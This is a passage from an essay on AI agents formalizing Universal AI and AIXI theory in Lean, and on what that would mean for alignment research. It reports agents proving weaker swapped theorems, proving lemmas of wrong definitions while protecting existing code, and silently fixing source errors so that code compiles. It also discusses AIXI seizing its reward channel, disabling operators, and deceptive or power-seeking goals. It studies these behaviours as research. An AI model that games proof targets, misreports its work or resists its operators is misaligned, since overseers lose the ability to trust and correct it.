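A careless definition of $M$ could make it 0 for every string. The correct formula for $M(x)$ sums $2^{-|p|}$ over minimal programs. Suppose a system instead sums over all inputs whose output begins with $x$. In the toy machine from the first section, every input that starts with 0 prints zeros forever. These inputs contribute 1/2 at each length, so their sum diverges and Lean gives $M(0)$ the value 0. The same happens for every string the machine can print. An $M$ that is always 0 still satisfies the semimeasure inequalities, so an agent could prove several lemmas about it before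 anyone noticed.

Wrong values can also lead a prover to a weaker theorem. If $V$ prints nothing and every string's complexity on $V$ is therefore 0, the correct invariance theorem becomes false, because it would bound the complexity of every string on $U$ by a single constant. The swapped version is still provable, so an agent that cannot prove the original might settle for the swapped one, even though the error is in the definition of `K`.

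Zhang and colleagues found a case of this kind. The textbook statement was that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation left out the condition that the matrices have inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies every assumption but does not contain the identity. Three human reviewers disagreed about the translation, scoring it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

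Later proofs that need the lemma may expose errors like these, but not always. In an online discussion of an agent called Gauss, a participant gave the example of formalizing "1/2 < 1" without specifying real numbers, which in Lean is a statement about natural numbers. Poiroux (2025), in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, confirmed that the team's work on prime numbers had produced wrong formalizations a few times. Later, the agent sometimes skipped the incorrectly formalized lemmas and sometimes used them.

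### Wrong definitions in the textbook runs

A wrong definition can do more damage than a wrong theorem because it affects everything that uses it. In the combinatorics run described by Gloeckle and colleagues, agents working on different chapters defined the same type of partition three times. The definitions were equivalent, so the main effect was extra work. Two of the files eventually switched to a shared definition. The third already had about 8,000 lines of supporting code, so the agents kept its version and proved it equivalent to the shared one.

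The Bender–Knuth map caused more serious trouble. It acts on a tableau, a grid of numbers that never decrease along a row and always increase down a column. For consecutive numbers such as 1 and 2, it leaves any 1 directly above a 2 unchanged, along with that 2. In each row, it then swaps the number of remaining 1s with the number of remaining 2s, so 1 2 2 becomes 1 1 2. The book takes five pages to define the map and prove that it produces another tableau.

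The agents wrote two definitions of this map, and both were wrong. One left out the rule about entries above and below and changed every entry it could. The other changed 2s from the wrong end, which would turn 1 2 2 into 1 2 1. Provers kept proving the lemmas that held for the wrong definitions. When a lemma was false, they recorded counterexamples but did not trace the problem back to the definition. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that their prompts made this worse by stressing progress on proofs, and that reviewer agents did too by insisting on protecting existing code.

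Rammal and colleagues found a related problem in ATLAS, where agents replaced foundational objects such as manifolds with much simpler ones. The experts who reviewed the formalization of Stanley's combinatorics text also found subtler errors than the two added axioms. One definition of an eigenvector did not require the vector to be nonzero, so the zero vector counted as an eigenvector for every number. One lemma assumed an equation that should have been proved. The experts concluded that the hardest statements were not faithful.

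*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* describes an agent that overlooked a condition at the end of a long definition while formalizing a logic textbook. The condition belongs to a rule that allows a step from "$y$ has property $P$" to "everything has property $P$", provided that nothing has been assumed about $y$. Without the condition, assuming that $y$ is even would be enough to conclude that every number is even. Earlier checks missed the omission. An agent then failed repeatedly to prove a later theorem, and it could not tell whether the theorem was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert had to trace the failure to the missing condition.

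### How often translated statements are unfaithful

The measured error rates vary widely, partly because the models and the material differ. Zhang and colleagues tested a GPT-5.2 agent on 227 university-level statements, and it produced 198 translations that compiled. Human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of these (27%) did not match the source. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced roughly 430 translations that compiled. A review of the rejected ones found four that did not match the source, but nobody reviewed the accepted ones, so the true number may be higher.

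Bai and colleagues ran a test closer to a UAI project, in which the statements had to fit together and the system also had to prove them. Experts compared 494 items from 20 optimization papers with the finished Lean code. They judged 21 (4%) unfaithful, although every project compiled without a `sorry`. The errors were concentrated in seven papers, and in the worst one 6 of 24 items were wrong. At the average rate, a UAI book with 154 targets would have six or seven wrong statements, and the damage would depend mostly on whether any were definitions.

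*M2F* (2026) reports that an expert compared every textbook theorem used as a proof target with its source and found none that needed correction. But Mathlib already had most of the definitions needed for those textbooks, and it lacks many of those needed for UAI.

Feedback from Lean helps a model write code that compiles, but some of that code no longer has the intended meaning. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 without tools produced 54 translations that compiled, and the model judges accepted 45 of them. With Lean's error messages, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The number of translations that compiled but that the judges rejected rose from 9 to 76.

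A related problem arises when the source is wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates the steps of students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In many cases the system corrected the student's mistake, despite instructions to preserve the meaning, because the code would not compile otherwise. An agent could repair the false lemma about computable functions in Leike and Hutter's paper in the same way. The result might be good mathematics, but readers would not learn that the paper contained an error.

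### How well language models detect errors

Language models can help judge whether a formal statement matches the original, but they make too many mistakes to be relied on alone. Zhang and colleagues accepted a translation only if it compiled and two models each gave it at least 9 points out of 10. On a random sample of 59 translations by another system, this rule agreed with the majority of human reviewers 92% of the time. The second model added little, since it accepted 99% of what the first accepted. M2F does not treat model reviewers as a guarantee, because they may miss the same errors as the translator.

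Models judge faithfulness less accurately on harder material. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, on about 1,500 statements, most of them textbook exercises, and its verdicts were right 84.5% of the time overall. But on 143 graduate-level statements, it flagged 78 as unfaithful, and only 40 of those were. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) similarly found that models catch most errors but raise many false alarms. Models are much better at spotting an explicit mismatch than a subtle change of meaning.

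False alarms become a larger problem as translators improve. Suppose a UAI project has 500 statements, of which 25 are wrong, and a judge misjudges 10% of the correct statements and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge catches 22 or 23 of the errors and misses the other two or three. It also flags about 47 correct statements, so a person has to review about 70 in total.

### Reading the definitions and checking what depends on them

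Expert reading can catch every type of error described so far, but it is slow and experts miss things. Pairs of reviewers in Zhang and colleagues' random sample agreed on only 76% to 91% of the translations. For a UAI project, the best use of expert time is checking the chain of definitions from machines and semimeasures to environments, values and policies, because an error in these definitions can spoil hundreds of theorems, while an error in a theorem at the end of a chapter may affect only that one.

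Mechanical checks can narrow the search. Rammal and colleagues' software draws a graph of which declarations depend on which and marks ten suspicious patterns. One is a proof that only returns an assumption, as both the `id` proof and the dominance "theorem" above do. Another is a Lean type class of which the project never constructs an example. That pattern would expose a universal prior that nobody has shown to exist, if the agents had defined the prior as a type class.

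To test a statement, ProofPatch, the tool developed by Che and colleagues, removes each assumption in turn and checks whether the proof still works. It also looks for counterexamples and tries to derive a contradiction from the assumptions. It would flag the swapped invariance theorem, since the proof works without `hU`. On the labelled statements, 88% to 96% of its warnings were correct, depending on how strictly Che and colleagues counted, but it found only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of the statements it missed were true and consistent but about the wrong thing.

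Numerical checks can find errors in the book as well as in the translation. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports 76 numerical warnings on the statements that Zhang and colleagues collected. None was a false alarm, and 37 pointed to defects in the source text. Nobody can calculate $K$ or $M$ for a universal machine, so this method has limited use for UAI. But a formalizer can apply the general definition of $M$ to the toy machine and prove that $M(0) = 3/4$ and $M(00) = 1/2$, a test that the version that sums over all inputs would fail.

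ProofPatch also tracks which reviews are out of date. It records every definition that a reviewed statement depends on, including those that don't appear in its text, and requests a new review if any of them changes in meaning. In a simulation on successive versions of Mathlib files, 118 of 12,898 reviews needed repeating. Comparing only the text of each theorem would have missed 78 of those 118.

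### Five test lemmas for K and M

Failing to prove a definition's known consequences is a warning that the formalization may be wrong. The following five consequences would make good tests of the definitions of prefix complexity $K$ and Solomonoff's $M$.

1. There is a constant $c$ such that $K(x) \le |x| + 2\log_2(|x|+1) + c$ for every string $x$. A machine that has no efficient way to copy its input fails this test.
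2. For every finite set $S$ of strings, $\sum_{x \in S} 2^{-K(x)} \le 1$. Plain complexity fails, and so does a $K$ that is 0 for several strings. The restriction to finite sets matters because Lean would give a divergent infinite sum the value 0, and the wrong definition would pass.
3. No program computes $K$, but a program can list every pair $(x, n)$ with $K(x) \le n$. An ordinary compression program's code length fails the first half. Complexity for machines with a halting oracle fails the second.
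4. $M(\epsilon) = 1$, and $M(x0) + M(x1) < M(x)$ for every string $x$. Every probability measure fails, as does an $M$ that is always 0. A universal mixture also fails, but only at the empty string, so a project that starts from mixtures should drop the first condition.
5. For every computable infinite sequence, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that $M$ gives each of its beginnings a value of at least $c$. The machine that copies its input fails on the sequence of zeros, where its values shrink like $2^{-n}$. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor fails on some sequence.

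The fifth test can use Mathlib's definition of a computable function, so it also compares the project's definitions with ones that other people have already checked. Most of these lemmas are close to theorems the project would prove anyway, so they add little work.

A definition can pass all three tests for $K$ and still be wrong. For example, $\min(2K(x), b(x)) + 1$, where $b(x)$ is the bound in the first test, passes them but is about twice as large as $K(x)$ for simple strings. The invariance theorem rules this function out, as long as the quantifiers are in the right order.

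Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) automate a similar idea in *The Faithfulness Gap*. A language model reads the original statement and proposes others that should follow from it or imply it, and Lean tests whether the same implications hold for the formal version. For example, invariance should imply that the complexity of a run of $n$ zeros on $U$ exceeds its complexity on $V$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $n$. The swapped theorem does not imply this. On a collection of statements with known errors, the method found 89.6% of the errors with 3% false alarms, while a model acting as a judge found 63.3%. The method can fail when Lean's automatic tools cannot prove an implication in time, which is likely for deep facts about $K$.

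### Independent versions and the boundary with the book

Two agents can formalize a definition separately and then try to prove their versions equivalent. An early attempt to do this for the Bender–Knuth map would have failed, because the two wrong versions disagreed. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, software proved 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations equivalent. The other 70 remained undecided, since a limited search may miss a proof. *FormaTheoria* (2026) recommends similar equivalence lemmas when sources state a definition differently, so that a theorem about one version also applies to the other.

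Agreement between two versions is weak evidence if both have the same origin. Two agents that copied the misprinted definition of universality could prove their versions equivalent, because no machine satisfies either one. UAI allows better comparisons. One agent could define $M$ with coin flips, another could define the universal mixtures, and a third could prove the theorem of Wood and colleagues that relates them. The project could also prove that its $K$ agrees with the one in Milovanov's library up to a constant. This would be a useful check because a misreading of one book is unlikely to appear in a definition that came from another.

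*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a workflow that focuses review on whether the Lean version of a paper matches the original. For each paper, a single file contains only the definitions and statements that appear in the paper. A language model that has not seen the paper translates this file back into ordinary mathematics, and another model compares the result with the original. A person can then view the versions side by side and record a verdict. The formalization of one paper on ride-hailing prices has 142,131 lines, but only 24 statements need review.

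Even so, by June 2026 people had reviewed only 10 of the 203 statements in the eleven papers that Garg counts as fully formalized, while the model judge had accepted 200. Most economists cannot read Lean well enough to help, and Garg admits to being unsure whether the Lean definition of one standard algorithm is right. A short file can also leave out important details. For example, a theorem about convex functions is the intended theorem only if the shared library defines "convex" correctly.

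Translating the UAI statements back into English would probably expose the swapped quantifiers, since "for every string there is a constant" visibly differs from the book's statement. It would not expose an $M$ that is 0 everywhere, because a theorem about $M$ would still look correct in English. The review file therefore needs to include the full definitions of $M$, $K$ and AIXI, down to the parts that come from Mathlib.

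## What the project would show about AI's value to alignment

Suppose AI agents finish formalizing a UAI textbook and experts approve every definition. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, would have a machine-checked theory of AIXI, an ideal agent. How useful it was to them would depend on whether AIXI is a good model of the AI systems they worry about. It is also unclear whether formalizing a known theory takes the same skills as alignment research. The evidence on both questions consists mainly of arguments and researchers' reports on their own work, so it is weaker than the evidence about provers.

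### Why some safety researchers study AIXI

Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist who works with Hutter, founded AIXI Labs, a London non-profit that launched in July 2026. It has a core team of three, with Hutter as research director, and its funders include the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. The group wants to strengthen the technical case that superintelligent AI threatens human survival, and to develop safeguards. It plans to prove results about variants of AIXI and then test them on agents built from language models.

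Wyeth (2026), in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, argues that AIXI makes the danger easy to see. Its action rule maximizes only reward, so nobody can mistake it for a friendly agent. For example, say ten cycles remain and honest work earns a reward of 0.5 per cycle. If AIXI could use one cycle to take control of its reward channel and then collect 1 in each of the other nine, it would do so, because its total reward would be 9 instead of 5.

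AIXI's environments can also contain traps, which are situations that no later action can undo. Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake and therefore learn by trying everything. AIXI Labs considers this assumption fatal for safety research, because no one can correct an agent that has disabled its operators.

Wyeth's other main argument is about what engineers can control. AIXI combines a predictor, whose workings may be opaque, with a planner that uses the predictions to pursue a stated goal. Pretrained language models resemble the predictor fairly well, since they output explicit probabilities. The planner is a worse match, because reinforcement learning produces behaviour without an explicit plan that anyone could inspect. Wyeth concedes this and warns that a career in AIXI research may have biased the assessment.

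The theory has produced at least one positive safety result. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes a generally intelligent agent, based on AIXI, that in the long run does not seek arbitrary power. The agent needs far too much computation to run, but the hope is that its design would still work in a practical system, "with proper analysis and justification".

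### A safety theorem worth checking

For prediction, changing the reference machine adds only a constant to Solomonoff's error bound. AIXI has no such protection, as Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove. Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as always doing nothing. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like the universal mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever deviates, $\nu$ gives it a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. Then define a new mixture:

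$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This mixture still gives a positive weight to every environment in AIXI's class, so it is universal too.

While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts of $\xi'$ predict the same percepts, so their shares stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$. If values are scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1, deviating is worth 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$. The agent therefore expects at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ from deviating, which is about 0.09 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. An agent that expects 0.3 from $\pi$ will never try anything else, even if another action would really earn 1 forever.

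Leike and Hutter call $\xi'$ a dogmatic prior. In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, but the prior makes it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

The agent's forecasts would not reveal the problem, because AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, and its false belief is about actions it never takes. The bad reference machine need not look suspicious either. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, programs for the original machine need at most 4 extra bits to run on it. Those 4 bits add about 1.4 to Solomonoff's error bound, but they can determine whether AIXI explores or does nothing.

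Leike and Hutter also show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose policy B did at least as well as policy A everywhere and better somewhere. The two policies must first choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever after A's action and 0 forever after B's. B does worse there, which contradicts the assumption. We therefore learn almost nothing about AIXI from the theorem that it is Pareto optimal, which is one of the easier theorems to formalize. A library that included that theorem but not the one about every policy would mislead its readers, even if all its proofs were correct.

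The dogmatic prior theorem would be a good early target for a UAI project. Its proof takes about a page and uses the definitions of environment, mixture and value together. Lean would also require a case that the printed proof omits. If $\varepsilon$ is greater than 1, the weights 1/2 and $\varepsilon/2$ add up to more than 1, so $\xi'$ is not a valid mixture. The theorem is still true in this case because no policy can be worth more than 1, so the condition on $\pi$ never holds. The version in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* specifies that $\pi$ is deterministic and changes the proof to cover classes of environments that do not contain the mixture. A formalizer would have to choose a version or prove both.

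More exploration can overcome a bad prior, but it can also be dangerous. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent whose average performance approaches the best possible whatever the reference machine. To achieve this, it must take actions it expects to be very harmful or dangerous, and it may end up in a trap. In an online discussion, *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, one participant suggests a learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's choices. A single forced deviation that earned a reward would refute $\nu$. But under another prior, the agent could expect hell only for deviations after the learning phase, and then the forced actions would provide no evidence against that belief.

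### An agent outside its own world

AIXI acts on its environment from outside, like a person playing a video game. Real AI systems run on computers that their own actions can affect, and they share the world with other AI systems. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an environment containing a second AIXI is not lower semicomputable, so it is outside the class of environments that the first AIXI considers.

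Critics have usually asserted embeddedness failures without proving them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant of AIXI called joint AIXI, which uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict actions and percepts as one sequence. This lets the agent treat its own actions as part of the world it is trying to explain.

Their test environment copies each action back as the next percept. If the agent chooses 0, 1, 1, 0, the joint sequence is 00111100. People would spot the pattern almost at once, yet Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail to learn it. For some infinite sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the correct next percept falls below a fixed number less than 1 infinitely often, so the product of these probabilities tends to 0. Ordinary AIXI's mixture includes the copying environment with a positive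 weight, so the corresponding product never falls below that weight.

The failure occurs because a semimeasure's probabilities can add up to less than 1. Suppose that joint AIXI gives 0.60 to the correct percept and 0.01 to the wrong one, with 0.39 missing. Rescaling the two so that they add up to 1 raises the correct percept to 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this change the predictions converge to the truth in every never-ending deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever actions the agent takes.

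Neither theorem settles how joint AIXI would behave. In the negative result, an adversary picks the actions, and the agent might never choose them. Whether rescaling also works for random environments is an open problem. Still, the theorems are more informative than the usual verbal objection because they identify a cause and a partial remedy.

They might also take little work to formalize. Wyeth and Hutter derive them from published theorems about predicting selected bits of a sequence, and *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4* lists a result on that subject. If that is the result needed, the main remaining work would be to define joint AIXI.

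Reflective oracles are a more ambitious way to answer the objection. Such an oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, and it may answer at random when any definite answer would contradict itself. A version of AIXI with a reflective oracle can consider environments that contain agents as powerful as itself. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program could approximate this agent. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the approach, but they note a serious limitation, which is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the theory implies about an AI that improves itself.

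The same limitation applies to most of UAI, since no real system can compute what AIXI computes. Wyeth replies that all theories simplify, but accepts that results about AIXI will hold for real systems only in the limit, if at all. The useful guarantees would be those that still hold despite an error of a constant factor. Wyeth doubts that such a guarantee could ensure that an AI has the right values, and hopes instead for a system that does little damage while it keeps asking people to clarify its goals. Even this hope calls for caution, because the dogmatic prior shows that 4 bits can completely change an agent's behaviour.

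### Whether trained systems resemble AIXI

AI companies use reward to shape a system's behaviour, but nothing guarantees that reward will become the system's goal. For example, a model rewarded for correct answers might learn to seek approval instead. Researchers call this the inner alignment problem. One reader of Wyeth's essay objects that AIXI cannot represent this problem, because the theory assumes the agent already has the goal its designer specified. Wyeth and Hutter have extended AIXI to goals other than reward, but the designer still specifies the goal.

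According to a comment on the launch of AIXI Labs, someone could plausibly define a series of agents that converge to AIXI, but it is much less clear that AI systems trained with popular methods will converge to it. Companies mostly train a model to predict text and then reward it on short tasks, partly because people can judge these fairly easily. The comment adds that developers will move to longer tasks only if reward still works as a signal of what they want, a requirement that AIXI's theory leaves out.

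Wyeth answers that AIXI has something close to an inner alignment problem. The source of its reward is part of the environment, so AIXI has to learn what produces reward. A bad prior could give it a persistent false belief about this, and from the outside it would seem to pursue the wrong goal.

Wyeth also expects future systems to keep learning from reward during long tasks, which would push them towards seeking it. The worry is that a system might pursue reward throughout training and then switch to another goal, perhaps when a new year begins. Wyeth asks why the new date would change the system's goal without also ruining its abilities, and suggests that a system that generalizes well enough to be dangerous may also keep pursuing reward in new situations.

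This last argument is weak. A system that loses an ability during training earns less reward, so training tends to correct the loss. But two goals that lead to the same behaviour throughout training earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the intended one. Wyeth admits to being confused about the question, and AIXI Labs says that its claim about convergence needs to be made more rigorous.

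For now, the critics have the better case on whether trained agents resemble AIXI. AIXI could still serve as a baseline, as another commenter on Wyeth's essay suggests, and researchers could study when and how closely trained agents behave like it. A job notice from AIXI Labs describes such experiments, which would test whether risk factors the theory predicts, such as deception or power-seeking, appear in agents built from language models. Lean can check the derivation of such a prediction, but testing whether it holds in practice requires experiments.

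### Demski's experiment with Claude and Lean

Abram Demski, who works on mathematical models of agency, reported in 2026 on two months of alignment research in which AI did much of the mathematics. He and Anson Berns studied trust between logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improve these probabilities over time. In Demski's model, one inductor stands for human scientific and philosophical progress and another for an improving AI. The aim is to find conditions under which the first can justifiably trust the second.

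Most of the work used Claude Opus 4.8, which Demski told to verify everything in Lean. Demski did not read the Lean proofs or even the formal statements, but asked the AI whether they formalized what the accompanying text claimed. Several times this uncovered large gaps between the claims and what Lean had verified, and Demski expected that more remained.

By then Demski had spent a couple of weeks trying to understand the results and expected to need at least two more to write them up. The Lean code had to match the written explanation, the explanation had to match the idea behind it, and the idea had to match reality. Lean could not check any of these matches. Demski knew the model was unrealistic in several ways. For example, it left out self-fulfilling predictions. Human judgment remained the bottleneck, and Demski could not confidently say that AI had sped up the research.

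This is one researcher's account, with no comparison project or count of the gaps. Asking a model about its own work is also a weak audit, so it probably missed some gaps. Opus 4.8 has since fallen far behind as a prover. A stronger prover would probably leave fewer gaps, but it might not be better at choosing a realistic model of trust.

The same problem has come up in other fields. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a charged-particle physics project in which AI proved a conjecture and wrote a complete Lean formalization under human supervision. After the work was finished, an expert reviewer found that a definition did not match the intended mathematics. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) raises the question of who will read the hypotheses once AI writes the proofs and machines check them. Statisticians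 can at least test an assumption against data. A theory of superintelligent agents depends even more on judgment because there are no examples of such agents to study.

### What success or failure would mean

A faithful formalization would show that AI can translate a large body of alignment-relevant theory into machine-checkable form and find gaps in it, such as the one in the published convergence proof. The formalization would also be useful in itself, because few people work on UAI and errors can go unnoticed for years. Researchers could build on the checked library without redoing its foundations.

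The project would not show that AI can choose the right concepts for a new theory. Solomonoff, Hutter and others decided decades ago to model prediction with semimeasures and agents with reward. The AI agents formalizing the textbook would still have to choose between formal versions of these ideas, but they would know from the book which ideas matter. In Demski's project, nobody had worked out in advance which ideas matter. Success also would not show that theorems about AIXI apply to deployed systems, because a correct proof does not establish that its assumptions hold for a particular language model.

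Failure would be harder to interpret. A UAI project might run out of money while building supporting definitions and lemmas, even though its agents could prove the main theorems easily once they had them. To find the cause, the project could rerun each failed target with one kind of help at a time:

| Help given in the rerun | Likely cause of the original failure if the rerun succeeds |
|---|---|
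| Background results from outside the book, as assumptions | Missing library material |
| A definition written by an expert | A poor choice of definition |
| A corrected version of the book's statement | An error in the book that the agents did not find |
| More computation | A budget that was too small |

If the AI provers failed to prove the theorem about AIXItl, for example, the project could give them a finished proof system inside Lean and have them try again. If they then succeeded, their first failure would be little evidence of how well they reason about agents. If they failed with every kind of help, the most likely explanation would be that they are weak at proving theorems.

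### Four measurements

The project should record the expert hours needed for each audited definition, including any repeated reviews after changes. Lines of code and completed theorems are poor substitutes, since AI can produce both without saving anyone's time. If a book needs 80 definitions and each takes an expert four hours, the total is 320 hours, or about two person-months. A newer model that halved the effort needed for the proofs but left this total unchanged would do little to relieve the bottleneck that Demski describes. The project could discourage careless reviewing by inserting some deliberately wrong definitions and reporting how many the experts catch.

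The project should also count the errors that the agents find in the books. *KAPPA* (2026), a system for checking statistics papers with Lean and language models, has a suitable method. It separates results proved in full from results that depend on listed outside assumptions. It records a problem in a paper only after independent confirmation, either from a Lean counterexample that reviewers have checked or from a second agent's review of the reasoning. Mistakes in the Lean translation are recorded separately and do not count against the paper.

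A UAI project would need one more category, for errors that an agent silently corrects, as it might with the false lemma about computable functions. Planted errors are a better test of this than well-known ones, because a model may have read the corrections to well-known errors. For example, the project could delete the assumption that rewards are non-negative, or replace a measure with a semimeasure in the proof of Solomonoff's bound, and see whether the agents report the change.

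To measure reuse, the project could leave some theorems unformalized, including those on the dogmatic prior and the failure of joint AIXI. Once the library was finished, agents with the same model and budget would try to prove them, some with the library and some with only Mathlib. If the proofs cost much less with the library, that would show it is valuable for new work. Over the following years, the project could also count how many results outsiders build on the library and how often they have to change its definitions. AIXI Labs would be an obvious first user.

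The last measurement is performance on unpublished questions. Researchers in the field could set aside problems they have solved but not yet published, so that no model could have seen the answers. Some should be precise conjectures. Wyeth and Hutter's paper contains a published example of this kind, the conjecture that ordinary AIXI's mixture does not dominate joint AIXI's. Solving such problems would show that AI can do research-level proofs, but the agents Mayer directed have already shown this in a neighbouring theory.

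Other problems should leave the definition open. For example, AIXI Labs asks how an ideal predictor should turn the universal semimeasure into a probability measure. AI systems and researchers could each propose an answer, and experts could rank the proposals without knowing who wrote them. A year later, the project could check which definitions had led to useful theorems. If the AI proposals did as well as the human ones, that would be direct evidence that AI systems have the judgment that formalizing a textbook cannot test.
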